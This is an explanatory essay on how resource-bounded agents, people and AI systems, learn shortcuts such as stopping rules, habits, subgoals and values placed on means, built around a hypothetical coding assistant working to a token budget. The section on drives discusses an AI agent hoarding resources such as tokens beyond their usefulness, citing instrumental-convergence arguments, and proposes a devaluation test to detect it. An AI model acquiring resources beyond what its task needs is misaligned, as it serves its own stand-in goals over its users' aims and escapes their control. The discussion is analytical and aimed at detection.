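# Which goal-relevant shortcuts should resource-bounded AI agents be expected to learn?

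## What is a resource-bounded agent, and what is a shortcut?

A resource-bounded agent has limited computation, time or memory for choosing its actions. People, animals and all computer programs that act are resource-bounded. Working out the best action usually takes more of these resources than the agent has, so it relies on shortcuts. A shortcut is anything that spares an agent from computing how an action serves its goal. Many shortcuts only save effort, but some may leave an agent pursuing money, energy or computing power after these have stopped being useful to it, which is one reason to ask which shortcuts AI systems learn.

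Suppose a company asks a software assistant built on a language model to fix a bug in a billing program, and limits it to 100,000 tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that such a model reads and writes. The program's code is two million tokens long, so the assistant cannot read it all, let alone trace how each possible change would affect every invoice. It has to decide which files to open, how long to reason about them, and when to stop and submit a fix.

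A bigger budget would make this job easier, but some problems grow too large for any budget. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. To check that 140 logically independent beliefs are all consistent, a person would have to go through about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations of true and false, which would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years.

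### Bounded rationality

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. He later named it bounded rationality. It was an alternative to the classical "economic man", who knows his options, can rank every outcome, and calculates which option leads to the best one. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any real complexity. In Simon's view, limits on computation are part of the problem an agent has to solve, much as an animal's top speed limits which escapes are open to it.

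Simon's best-known illustration is a house sale in which offers arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer above it. Psychologists call such a threshold an aspiration level, and Simon called the strategy satisficing. The software assistant satisfices if it submits the first repair that passes the company's tests.

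In Simon's house-selling example, the best acceptance threshold on any day equals the price the seller can expect by waiting and setting all later thresholds optimally. To calculate it, a seller needs nearly complete knowledge of the odds of future offers. Simon thought that real sellers instead start with a high threshold and adjust it as offers come in, without calculating probabilities. The threshold is a shortcut that makes each decision easier, and sellers set it using a second, cruder shortcut.

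### Perfect, calculative and bounded-optimal agents

Simon's approach yielded good thresholds for certain problems but no general account of how to design a limited agent. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian criticized this gap in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) and supplied definitions to fill it.

A *perfectly rational* agent always acts to maximise its expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Choosing an action takes computation, and therefore time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually returns the action that would have been best when it began to deliberate. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that picks the right move but may take 10^50 times too long, and so loses on time under tournament rules. Similarly, an assistant that always read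 the whole billing program would eventually find a correct repair, but only after using twenty times its budget.

One remedy is metareasoning, which means deciding what to think about, how, and when to stop. But requiring the agent to do this perfectly creates another problem, because choosing among computations is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. The statistician Leonard Savage described a version of this difficulty in 1967, in a draft passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Under standard theory, a person asked to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking, but suspected that it would lead to paradox.

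Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by optimising over programs instead of over single actions or single trains of thought. Let *M* be a machine, *L* the set of programs that *M* can run, and **E** the range of environments the agent may meet, each with its probability. Write *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) for the average utility that results from running program *l* on *M* across those environments. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program

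*l*\* = argmax over *l* in *L* of *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

where "argmax" means "whichever choice makes the following quantity largest". A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them scores best, and the agent can meet the standard by definition. Finding that program may still be very hard.

Under this definition, the best program depends on the machine, so a shortcut that suits a small budget may be a poor one for a large budget. The program is also best on average over **E**, so it can act badly in a particular situation, even predictably, if that situation is rare or if handling it properly would slow down everything else.

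### The resource-rational objective

Psychologists took over this idea to explain human thought. Resource rationality means making the best use of limited computation, counting both the quality of the decision and the cost of reaching it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, state the objective for a single decision. In words: out of the procedures that the agent can actually carry out, choose the one that maximises expected utility minus the expected cost of computation. In simplified notation, with *H* for the set of feasible procedures,

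*h*\* = argmax over *h* in *H* of { E[*u*(result) | *h*] − E[cost | *h*] }

The amount subtracted includes what the agent gives up elsewhere, since time and attention spent on one decision are no longer available for the next. The value of computation applies the same subtraction to one more step of thought. It is the expected improvement in the decision from that step, minus what the agent uses and gives up to take it.

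To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose a correct repair is worth 100 points to the company and the assistant has three feasible ways to look for the fault.

| Procedure | Tokens used | Chance of a correct repair | Net value at 1 point per 1,000 tokens | Net value at 3 points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the last file changed | 5,000 | 60% | 55 | 45 |
| Read the last ten files changed | 20,000 | 80% | 60 | 20 |
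| Read every file that touches invoices | 90,000 | 95% | 5 | −175 |

The most accurate procedure is not the best choice at either token price. The assistant should read ten files at the lower price and one at the higher. Reading all two million tokens is not in the table because it is not in *H*. Russell and Subramanian proved a result of the same form. If an agent loses a fixed amount of utility per unit of time, the best program runs the single decision procedure whose quality minus that loss is highest.

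Lieder and Griffiths turn the objective into a research method with five steps, here applied to the assistant:

1. Describe the problem that the agent solves and what a solution would be (find the faulty line and correct it).
2. Posit the procedures that the agent could use, what each costs, and how much extra accuracy is worth.
3. Find the procedure that strikes the best balance between accuracy and cost.
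4. Compare that procedure's predictions with what the agent does.
5. Where they disagree, revise the description of the problem or of the agent's resources, then repeat the analysis or stop.

*Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) set out a four-step version earlier. Neither version implies that the agent solves the equation in its head. In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, development and lifelong learning solve it and leave a person with a simple rule ready to use. For an AI system, training would do this. Lieder and Griffiths also concede that experience of the world is limited, so we can expect the rule to be good only relative to the environments the learner has met.

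The fifth step is open to the objection that a researcher who may keep adjusting the assumed costs can make almost any behaviour come out as optimal. Lieder and Griffiths allow the analysis to stop even when people still deviate substantially from the model, provided that the modeller has made a reasonable attempt to capture the constraints. They describe resource rationality as a methodological device and say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. The method therefore makes predictions only when the researcher fixes the procedures and their costs before looking at the behaviour. This should be easier, at least in part, with software than with brains, because researchers can count an assistant's tokens, but nobody has a comparable measure of the resources a network needs to learn one procedure instead of another.

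### Four kinds of shortcut

Shortcuts differ in which piece of the calculation they remove.

*Rules for stopping or narrowing thought* cut deliberation short. They include the house-seller's threshold and heuristics, which are decision rules that ignore some of the available information. Lieder and Griffiths describe a person who hopes to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. The second always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five. The assistant follows a heuristic when it opens the most recently changed files and ignores the rest.

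An agent using a *stored response* acts without deliberating. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a habit as a well-practised behaviour that a cue sets off automatically, without the goal in mind. Habits presumably leave working memory free for other things. An assistant is using a stored response if it reinstalls a certain library whenever it meets a certain error message, without checking whether the library is at fault.

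*Subgoals* are intermediate states that an agent plans towards before planning the rest. In Simon's chess example, a player at move 20 searches for a line leading to a clearly won position, perhaps at move 30, rather than for the best move. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow roughly 10^24 legal continuations. In the two middle-game positions Simon tried, this kind of search reduced the number to fewer than 100. The assistant might set a subgoal of reproducing the fault on demand, and think about repairs only after that.

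The remaining kind, *values placed on means*, also appears in Simon's paper. An agent facing a long series of decisions cannot plan the whole series at the outset. Simon suggested that it could score each option by its immediate pay-off and by the position it leaves the agent in for later, which he glossed as "saving, liquidity". Calculating the exact value of that position would require planning beyond the agent's horizon, so the agent uses a stand-in value instead. For example, if the company lets unspent tokens carry over to the next job, the assistant can treat each leftover token as worth a little without working out which future repair will need it.

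These kinds of shortcut can go wrong in different ways. A bad stopping rule leads to a bad decision, and a bad habit makes an agent repeat one action in the wrong situation. An agent that values a means values it regardless of how it gets it, so an agent that overvalues tokens can use whatever skill it has to find new ways of collecting them.

### Drives, and a test for them

A drive is a disposition to pursue something across many situations, including some where it does not serve the agent's goal. This differs from choosing a means by calculating that it will help in the case at hand. An assistant that saves 30,000 tokens because it has looked at the next job and expects to need them is calculating. If it saves them on every job, including the last, it has something closer to a drive. An agent is hoarding when a drive leads it to gather or keep a resource beyond the point where the expected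 benefit of using it outweighs what the agent gives up to get or keep it.

Writers on AI have often used "drive" more loosely. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used it for tendencies, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, that advanced AI systems will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word misleading for goals that an agent adopts as means to other goals. He pointed out that most people in modern societies have reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

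Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help them achieve their final goals. Acquiring resources is the standard example. Theorists dispute how far the thesis holds. It concerns what agents have reason to do, and doesn't specify whether a limited agent would work out the usefulness of resources each time or learn to value them for their own sake.

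Calculation and drive can produce the same behavior as long as the means stays useful. The devaluation test, which comes from experiments on rats, separates them by removing the usefulness and observing whether the agent still pursues the means. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, without any lever pressing, the experimenter pairs the pellets with an injection that makes the rat ill, until the rat will no longer eat them. A control group gets the same pellets and injections, but on separate days. Each rat then returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, because a rat that received pellets could learn anew that pressing brings something unpleasant. If the rats with the aversion press less than the controls, they were pressing for the food. If they press just as much, they are pressing out of habit, since they would refuse the food.

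Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used a slightly different control group, rats that had learned to dislike another food they had received without working for it. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. Longer training can reverse this result, but the amount of practice alone doesn't determine whether a habit forms. Bouton reports habits after about 360 rewarded presses under one training schedule and none after about 1,054 under another.

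A weakness of this test is that the devaluation may not have worked. In an influential experiment, volunteers pressed keys to earn snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Those with three days' practice kept pressing for that snack, while those with one day's practice slowed down. Three later studies failed to find this effect of practice, and in two of them most participants kept pressing even after a single day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that the snack still had some value, since a full person can earn food to eat later. They ran the task on 107 students with money instead of food, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Habit-like pressing fell drastically, and it was more likely among students who had misunderstood the instructions. Much of the pressing that had looked like habit was probably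 people pursuing a snack they still wanted.

The same care applies to the assistant. Suppose that leftover tokens carried over throughout its training, and that it learned to finish jobs with plenty unused. The researchers then tell it that leftovers expire, give it no feedback to relearn from, and count what it saves. If it keeps saving while its repairs get worse, it may have failed to register the new rule, or it may be acting on the chance that the old one will return. In either case, its saving would be calculated. It may instead be repeating a stored response, and the researchers can help test for this by offering it a way of gaining tokens that it never met in training. It has a reason to accept if it values tokens, but not if it only has a habit tied to the old routine. The researchers would still need to see the pattern on several different kinds of job before calling it a drive,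 since habits, as Bouton notes, depend heavily on the context in which the animal learned them.

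## How much thinking is worth its cost?

Suppose an agent has to choose between option A, which is worth 5 points, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. The agent can find out B's value by doing one computation. If it chooses without doing the computation, it should take A, because B is worth only 4 on average. If it does the computation first, it gets 8 from B half of the time and 5 from A the other half, which averages 6.5. The computation improves the decision by 1.5 points on average, so it is worth doing only if the resources it uses are worth less than 1.5 points.

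An agent can decide whether to keep thinking by calculating the value of computation, an idea that the computer scientists Russell and Wefald developed in the early 1990s. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition as the improvement a computation brings if the agent continues optimally afterwards, minus the cost of that computation and any further ones. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

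All of the improvement comes from the chance that the agent will change its choice. If A were worth 9, learning about B could never change the choice, so any computation spent on it would be wasted. Similarly, an assistant fixing a billing program has no reason to read a file if it would submit the same repair whatever the file contained.

The answer changes when the agent can use one computation for many choices. If B keeps its value over 20 choices and the agent remembers the result, the computation adds 1.5 points to each choice, or 30 in all. A computation that uses up 10 points is a net loss for a single choice but a net gain by the seventh. The agent is then relying on a stored response, which is only good while B's value stays the same. If that value is redrawn and the agent keeps choosing B without noticing, it gets 4 points on average, less than if it had never computed anything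 and always chosen A.

The figure of 30 assumes that the agent learns nothing from what it receives. If choosing B reveals B's value, the agent can try B instead of computing. Its first choice then yields 4 points on average, rather than the 6.5 it would average after the computation, but it learns just as much. With two or more choices ahead, no computation is worth more than 2.5 points to such an agent, however many choices follow. Agents have less reason to compute when they lose little by trying an option.

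Longer chains of thought are harder to value, because the benefit of one computation can depend on what the agent computes next. A common "myopic" approximation values each computation as if the agent had to choose immediately afterwards. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proved that whenever the myopic rule favours computing, the optimal rule does too. The reverse does not hold, so a myopic agent can stop too early. Suppose that A is worth 6 and that B is the sum of two parts, each worth 0 or 4 with equal chance. Each part takes a separate computation to reveal. Learning one part cannot improve the choice, because it raises B's expected value to 6 at most. The myopic agent therefore takes A at once, even though learning both parts could reveal that B is worth 8. The optimal agent checks the first part if each computation reduces the agent's payoff by less than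 a third of a point, and checks the second only if the first is worth 4.

### Deriving a shortcut

Hay and colleagues' general tool for such problems is the metalevel Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step. It consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and the rewards. A rule that picks an action in every state is called a policy. In the metalevel version, the agent's moves are thoughts:

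- A state *b* is what the agent currently believes.
- An action is a computation *c*, or the decision to stop thinking and act.
- The transition probabilities describe how a computation may change belief *b* into a new belief *b*′.
- The reward is −λ for each computation, where λ is its cost. On stopping, it is the expected value of the option that looks best given *b*.

The value of being in a belief state, for an agent that thinks optimally from there on, is

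*V*(*b*) = max { value of stopping in *b*, max over *c* of ( −λ + E[*V*(*b*′)] ) }

In the example with options A and B, the agent begins without knowing B's value. Stopping there is worth 5, and computing B's value is worth 6.5 − λ. If λ is below 1.5, the best policy is to look at B and take the better option. If λ is above 1.5, it is to take A without looking, which is a heuristic because it ignores information the agent could have had. We can derive this heuristic from the problem and λ instead of having to guess it.

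Familiar heuristics for planning are policies of this kind too, and each comes close to optimal only in some environments.

| Heuristic | Policy | Where it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Stop once the best plan found is worth more than a threshold | Options look alike before inspection, and each costs the same to inspect |
| Pruning | Drop a line of action once its value falls below a threshold | Later gains rarely make up for early losses |
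| Depth limit | Ignore anything more than a few steps away | Distant outcomes vary too little to change the choice |
| Best-first search | Explore whichever plan currently looks best | Large gains and losses can turn up at any step, and thinking is expensive |

An agent that limits how many steps ahead it plans saves effort when the important consequences come early, but it will miss a disaster at the last step. To predict which heuristic an agent will use, researchers therefore need to know both how much computation its thinking takes and where in its environment the important consequences occur.

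### How people plan

Psychologists can't observe thinking directly, so they need a task that reveals it through behavior. In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues used a task called Mouselab-MDP. Participants plan a route through a map whose stops hide gains and losses, and they click on a stop to reveal its value. Each click stands for one computation. The group later ran four larger experiments comparing the optimal policy with a wide range of heuristics.

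In the first of these, 95 people moved a cartoon spider through a web with 16 hidden stops, making three moves per trip. Each stop was worth −10, −5, +5 or +10 points with equal probability. Clicking on a stop revealed its value but forced a three-second wait, and people could click only on stops next to the start or next to one they had already revealed. The web has eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion possible click sequences, so a person's clicks show far more about how they plan than their final route does.

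The researchers built 48 heuristic models by combining each of three search orders with every subset of four rules for cutting planning short. The search orders were best-first, breadth-first (look at all the next steps before any later ones) and depth-first (follow one route to its end before starting another). The four rules were satisficing, pruning, depth limits, and stopping once the best route is far enough ahead of the runner-up. The heuristic models had three to nine adjustable parameters. The optimal model had one main parameter, the cost of a click, and a few more for random error. The researchers fitted each model to some of a person's trials and tested it on the rest.

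In this web, the optimal policy resembles best-first search. Between 75% and 100% of its clicks fall on a route that currently looks best, depending on the cost of a click. People clicked on such a route 81.5% of the time, and random clicking would do so about 52% of the time. The optimal model also predicts that people who click more will follow best-first search less closely, and they did. When clicks cost little, only an outstanding route justifies stopping early, and an unexplored route is more likely to turn out to be outstanding than one that already looks fairly good. Like the optimal policy, people stopped mainly when one route had a clear lead, though they gave the lead too little weight.

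People earned only 0.92 points per trip less than the maximum possible for the number of clicks they made. The optimal model predicted their clicks better overall than any heuristic, but its lead was small when the researchers compared the models person by person. The optimal model fitted 45 people best, a best-first model fitted 41, and other models fitted nine.

The second experiment, with 298 people, tested whether planning changes with the environment. Each person saw one of three kinds of map, all with four routes of five stops. If only the first stop on each route can hold a large gain or loss, the optimal policy is close to breadth-first search. If only the last stop can hold one, the optimal policy is close to depth-first search, and if all stops are alike, it is close to best-first search. People's clicks followed the order that suited their map. But on the maps where all stops were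 alike, a best-first heuristic predicted the clicks better than the optimal model did.

In the third experiment, 291 people could click on any stop at any time. When the largest amounts lay at the ends of the routes, people usually began there and worked backwards, as the optimal policy does. But they also had a bias towards searching forward. When all stops had the same range of values, 92.4% of their clicks moved forward from the start or from a stop they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the optimal policy.

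The bias reappeared in the fourth experiment, in which 93 people acted as travel agents and typed in city names to see hotel prices. It was so strong that the optimal model predicted their behavior best only after the researchers added a term for it. People broke the forward order in 7.2% of lookups, and were more likely to break it when doing so was more useful.

Nobody has established where this bias comes from. The researchers suggest that people bring it from everyday life, where they often have to imagine their way forward to tell which situations they could reach, and where picturing what an action leads to is easier than working out which action led to a result. The bias did little harm on the maps where all stops were alike, because strictly forward planning scores nearly as well there.

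Across the four experiments, the optimal model outperformed the heuristics in seven of the eight environments, with the forward bias included where it mattered. It is less clear how people come so close to the optimal policy. They do not seem to do it by looking one computation ahead, since the myopic model generally predicted their clicks poorly. The puzzles were small, and everything a person had revealed stayed on the screen, so people may plan much less well when they have to hold the plan in their heads.

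### Heuristics nobody had proposed

Callaway's group tested heuristics that psychologists had already named, but solving a metalevel process can also turn up new ones. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, looked for the best shortcuts in a game where the player picks one of six gambles. Each gamble pays a different amount under each of four outcomes. The player knows how likely the outcomes are, but has to click to see each of the 24 payoffs, usually for a fee. The researchers varied the fee, the size of the stakes and how unequal the odds were, to make 50 versions of the game. An algorithm found a near-optimal policy for each version, and the researchers sorted the resulting click sequences into groups. Four strategies emerged:

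- *Take-The-Best* compares the gambles on the most likely outcome and ignores the rest. Psychologists already knew of it.
- *Weighted-Additive*, also well known, looks at practically everything and works out what each gamble pays on average.
- *Satisficing-Take-The-Best* was new. It looks at payoffs for the most likely outcome one at a time, and stops at the first that is high enough.
- *SAT-TTB+*, also new, starts in the same way and then checks the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles.

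When 2,368 people played the game, their clicks fell into the same four groups, plus a fifth in which people gambled without looking at anything. People also changed strategy much as the model did. They used Satisficing-Take-The-Best, the most frugal of the four, more often as the fee rose, and Take-The-Best more often when one outcome was much more likely than the others. They gathered more information when the stakes rose.

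They still earned only 57.1% as many points as the model, and made 3.8 fewer clicks per game. Krueger and colleagues attribute 63% of the shortfall to people choosing the wrong strategy for the game, and over half of that to gambling blindly when looking first would have been worthwhile. The theory was good at predicting which shortcuts people have and how circumstances affect their use, but worse at predicting whether a person would use the right one on a given occasion.

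### Pursuing a goal with limited attention

In the clicking tasks, the main limit is on how much information people collect. People can also struggle to think through information they already have. Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, using a simulated farm on an alien planet. Participants had ten rounds to bring five measures of the farm's condition to target values by adjusting inputs such as nutrients and pesticides. The screen showed every value and causal link, but the measures affected one another, so the effects of an adjustment were hard to work out. The score combined the distance from the target after the last round with a small penalty for the inputs used, and lower scores were better.

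The researchers compared an optimal planner, which works out all ten rounds together, with models that have limited resources. A planner with a short horizon takes whatever step brings the farm closest to the target in the current round. A planner with limited attention considers all ten rounds but ignores some of the farm's causal links, because each link it includes uses some of its attention. Two other models have both limits.

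The 111 participants in the analysis had a median score of 116, against 4.7 for the optimal planner. They typically changed two inputs at a time while the optimal planner changed four, as limited attention would suggest. Their adjustments also varied much more in size from round to round than the planner's, which fits a short horizon. The researchers estimated that one of the resource-limited models best describes more than 97% of people. The model with both limits wrongly predicted that people would do better in situations the researchers had selected as easy. The median scores were 117.3 in those situations and 116.4 in the others.

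The planner with a short horizon tries to get close to the target in every round, although the score, apart from the penalty for inputs, depends only on how close the farm is to the target after the tenth round. Closeness in the earlier rounds is a stand-in value that usually helps. On a farm where the best route to the target began by moving away from it, this planner would go wrong from the first round.

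### Can the right costs make any behaviour look rational?

Prystawski and colleagues fitted the cost of attention and the size of the planner's steps to each participant separately. This brings back an objection about adjustable costs that several commentators raised when Lieder and Griffiths published their method. Bates, Sims and Jacobs complained that the assumed limit changes between topics, from time to memory to attention, with no restriction on what counts as one. They warned that this could lead to "just-so" theorizing. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities they have been told. A researcher can describe them as choosing badly, or as choosing perfectly with a distorted picture of the probabilities, and their choices may fit both descriptions.

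Davis and Marcus argued that if any feature of the brain can count as a limit, the claim that the brain does its best within its limits is meaningless. They also listed failures that do not seem plausibly explained by saving effort, such as parachutists forgetting to pull the ripcord. Lieder and Griffiths replied that researchers should base their assumptions about how much effort thinking takes on evidence, or else test them, and that isolated failures are compatible with a way of thinking that is best on average. That is correct, but it means that examples like the parachutists cannot refute the theory.

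Experiments that fix the cost in advance are a better test. In their earlier study, Callaway and colleagues charged one point per click. With the cost fixed at that value and only random error left to fit, the optimal policy predicted the clicks of 51 people better than the rival strategies did. It also correctly predicted that the more clicks people had already made, the less valuable a route they would settle for. On average, the computations people chose had 86.8% of the highest value of computation available. All the models left most of the variation in individual clicks unexplained, partly because many clicks in this task are interchangeable.

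Fixing the cost also makes it possible to show that the theory is wrong. In the same study, people preferred to look at the first stop on a route before the second, although either order is equally good under the optimal policy. In the gambling game, Krueger and colleagues tried adding a hidden cost per click large enough to explain how little information people gathered, but it accounted for only 23% of the shortfall in points.

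The objection defeats any general claim that people are resource-rational, but it is weaker against specific predictions. A researcher who adjusts the cost per click mainly changes how much planning the model predicts, and has little control over how the predicted order of clicks changes when the large rewards move from the start of a route to the end. The added term for forward bias is more vulnerable. The bias appeared in several tasks, but the term only describes it, so critics can fairly call it a patch until someone measures how much effort backward planning takes.

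### What carries over to artificial agents

Metalevel decision processes come from AI research on using limited computing time well, and their definition doesn't refer to brains. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) applies them both to people and to other agents with limited hardware. They have also improved artificial planners. Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs, estimates how good a move is by sampling ways the game could continue. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) describes how researchers significantly improved this method by using the value of information to decide which first move to explore.

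Metareasoning takes computation too, but *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that such programs can do better with a moderate amount of it than with either extreme. Picking computations at random takes almost no effort but gives the worst results, while myopic estimates require little enough computation to be worth making. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) applies this framework to language model reasoning, though only experiments can show whether those models use their tokens where they help most.

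Predictions that depend on the structure of the problem are the most likely to carry over to AI agents. Any agent with limited resources for thinking has reason to think less when thinking uses more of them, to look first where outcomes vary most, and to store answers it will need again. The details depend on which computations the agent can do and what resources each one uses. A route-planning program that can search backwards from the destination as easily as forwards has no reason to share the human forward bias. A computer also has no reason to adjust only two of the farm's four inputs, since the optimal planner that did so much better than people on that task was an ordinary computer program.

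Ma and Woodford noted in another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths that experience also matters. The people in the planning experiments practiced with immediate feedback on maps that all followed the same rules. An assistant trained on one company's bugs may learn to look first in files that rarely cause bugs elsewhere.

The limits and penalties an artificial agent faces in training shape its shortcuts, and they may not match what its users want to save. Suppose the company scores its assistant only on whether the repair works, and cuts it off at 100,000 tokens. The assistant then has reason to use its tokens on the most promising files first, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to stop before the limit. If the company instead deducts points for every token, the theory predicts that the assistant will learn to stop early, and how early depends on the size of the deduction.

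## Which rules, habits and subgoals do limited learners adopt?

People in the clicking experiments had to use time or points to get information. But an agent that can see everything without using either still has to store the rule that turns information into a choice, and a complicated rule takes up more memory than a simple one. A learner with little memory can therefore end up using heuristics even when it has no reason to hurry. Which heuristics it learns depends on what stays the same from one task to the next.

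### Rules that fit in a small memory

Suppose the software assistant has to guess which of two files contains a fault. It knows four things about each file, which psychologists call cues: how recently someone changed it, how long it is, how many faults it has had, and how often the rest of the program uses it. An agent with plenty of memory would learn a weight for each cue, multiply that weight by the difference between the files on that cue, and add up the results. Two well-known heuristics simplify this sum. One-reason decision-making uses only the most important cue, which amounts to weights of (1, 0, 0, 0). Equal weighting counts every cue the same, with weights of (1, 1, 1, 1).

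Binz, Gershman and colleagues, in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, asked when a learner would discover these heuristics by itself. They used meta-learning, which means training a system on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Their system was a recurrent neural network, a kind that carries information forward from one step to the next. Each task consisted of ten choices between two options, with feedback after each choice, and the correct weights changed from task to task. Training minimised

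prediction error + penalty × description length

where the description length is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the network's connection strengths. The researchers call this method bounded meta-learned inference. With no penalty, the network behaves much like an ideal statistician. With a large penalty, it keeps only the connections that do most to improve its predictions.

The researchers trained networks in three environments:

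- *Known ranking.* The cues always appeared in order of importance, but a high value could be a good sign in one task and a bad sign in the next. The penalised network used only the top cue. The researchers drew the weights at random from a bell curve, which makes the largest of four about 1.5 on average and the smallest about 0.3, ignoring signs. The top cue therefore carries much of the information, and the network only has to learn which way it points.
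- *Known directions.* A high value was always a good sign, but the order of importance varied. The penalised network weighted all the cues equally. Adding them up gives a good guess even before any feedback, and the network needs no connections for telling the cues apart.
- *Neither.* The penalised network learned a different weight for each cue. No simpler rule works across these tasks, since the first cue is no more likely to matter than the fourth, and a plain sum mixes good signs with bad ones.

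Networks trained without the penalty favoured the heuristics only weakly, mostly in the first few choices of a task, when they had little feedback to learn from. A lasting heuristic required both knowledge of the environment and limited memory.

Binz and colleagues then gave the same kinds of task to students, who predicted the winners of sports contests between aliens. All the cues were freely visible on the screen. Each student did 30 tasks, with ten choices in each.

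| What the students knew | Students | Strategy that described most of them best | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of four cues | 28 | One cue (23 students) | 68.3% |
| Directions of four cues | 24 | Equal weighting (all 24) | 73.9% |
| Neither, with two cues | 27 | Weighted combination, as in the penalised network (22) | 71.6% |

Earlier studies, by contrast, had found little sign that people use heuristics when information is free. The students improved within each task but not from one task to the next, which suggests that they already knew these strategies or worked them out from the instructions. In the first two experiments, students whose choices fitted a larger penalty also tended to decide faster.

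The third experiment is the weakest. The researchers first ran it with four cues, but many students did little better than chance, so they reduced the number to two. They also adjusted the penalty to fit people's choices, although the predictions about which environment produces which heuristic came from simulations. Another limitation is that the researchers designed the environments themselves. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) instead used language models to generate large numbers of realistic tasks. Learners trained on these tasks predicted people's choices in 15 experiments better than several established models did.

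### Habits as compressed policies

An agent can save more memory by letting its actions depend less on the situation. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, measure this dependence as policy complexity, the amount of information about the situation that the agent uses to choose its action. In symbols, it is the average of

log₂ [ π(*a*|*s*) / *P*(*a*) ]

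where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *P*(*a*) is how often the agent takes that action overall. An agent that acts the same way everywhere has a policy complexity of zero.

Policy compression means earning as much reward as possible without exceeding a limit on complexity. The best policy has the form

π\*(*a*|*s*) ∝ *P*\*(*a*) × exp[ β*Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for the action in that situation, and β is larger when the agent can use more memory. The factor *P*\*(*a*) biases the agent towards the actions it takes most often, and this bias is the habit.

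For example, suppose an error message has two possible causes. In 80% of jobs, a library is broken and the assistant should reinstall it. In the other 20%, a setting is wrong and the assistant should correct it. The log shows which cause applies. The assistant earns one point for the right response and nothing for the wrong one. The table gives the best policy at three levels of complexity.

| | 0.72 bits | 0.25 bits | 0 bits |
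|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstalls when the library is broken | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Reinstalls when the setting is wrong | 0% | 44% | 100% |
| Jobs done correctly | 100% | 90% | 80% |

With 0.25 bits, the assistant gets 90% of jobs right and makes nearly all its mistakes on the rarer cause. Reaching the same accuracy with mistakes at the same rate on both causes would take 0.36 bits. If β is below about 1.39, the best policy is to ignore the log and always reinstall. That threshold would drop to about 0.14 if correcting a wrong setting earned three points instead of one. We should therefore expect limited learners to form habits where one action is usually right and the exceptions matter little.

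Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one task, one key always earned a reward. A second key worked just as well for two of the pictures, but people preferred the key that worked for all three. They earned more, with a less complex policy, than in a control condition where each picture had its own key. In another task, one picture appeared three times as often as the others. When people made a mistake on the other two pictures, they were more likely to press the frequent picture's key than the remaining wrong key, but the effect was small.

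As predicted, people also adopted simpler policies and relied more on the common key when they had one second to respond instead of two. This is weaker evidence against the rival models, because they had no mechanism for a deadline to change behavior. The theory doesn't specify how quickly the mental burden grows with complexity. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that a burden that grows with the square of complexity best fits people's behavior.

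The formula describes an agent that has finished learning, so it does not predict how long a habit will outlast its usefulness. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with an agent made of two networks. A default network, penalized for its description length, learns a simple summary of the agent's usual behavior. A control network chooses the actions but is penalized for departing from the default.

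The researchers trained this agent to walk to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one goal more often than the other. The complete agent could reach both. Without the control network, it always went to the more common goal, because the default network had learned to ignore the cue.

In a second simulation, similar to the devaluation test, the agent pressed a lever for rewards, which later began to arrive whether it pressed or not. After a short training period, the agent soon stopped pressing. After a long one, it continued for much longer, because the default network had learned to press and the control network was penalized for doing anything else. This matches the classic finding that practice makes behavior less flexible, though later experiments have not always reproduced it.

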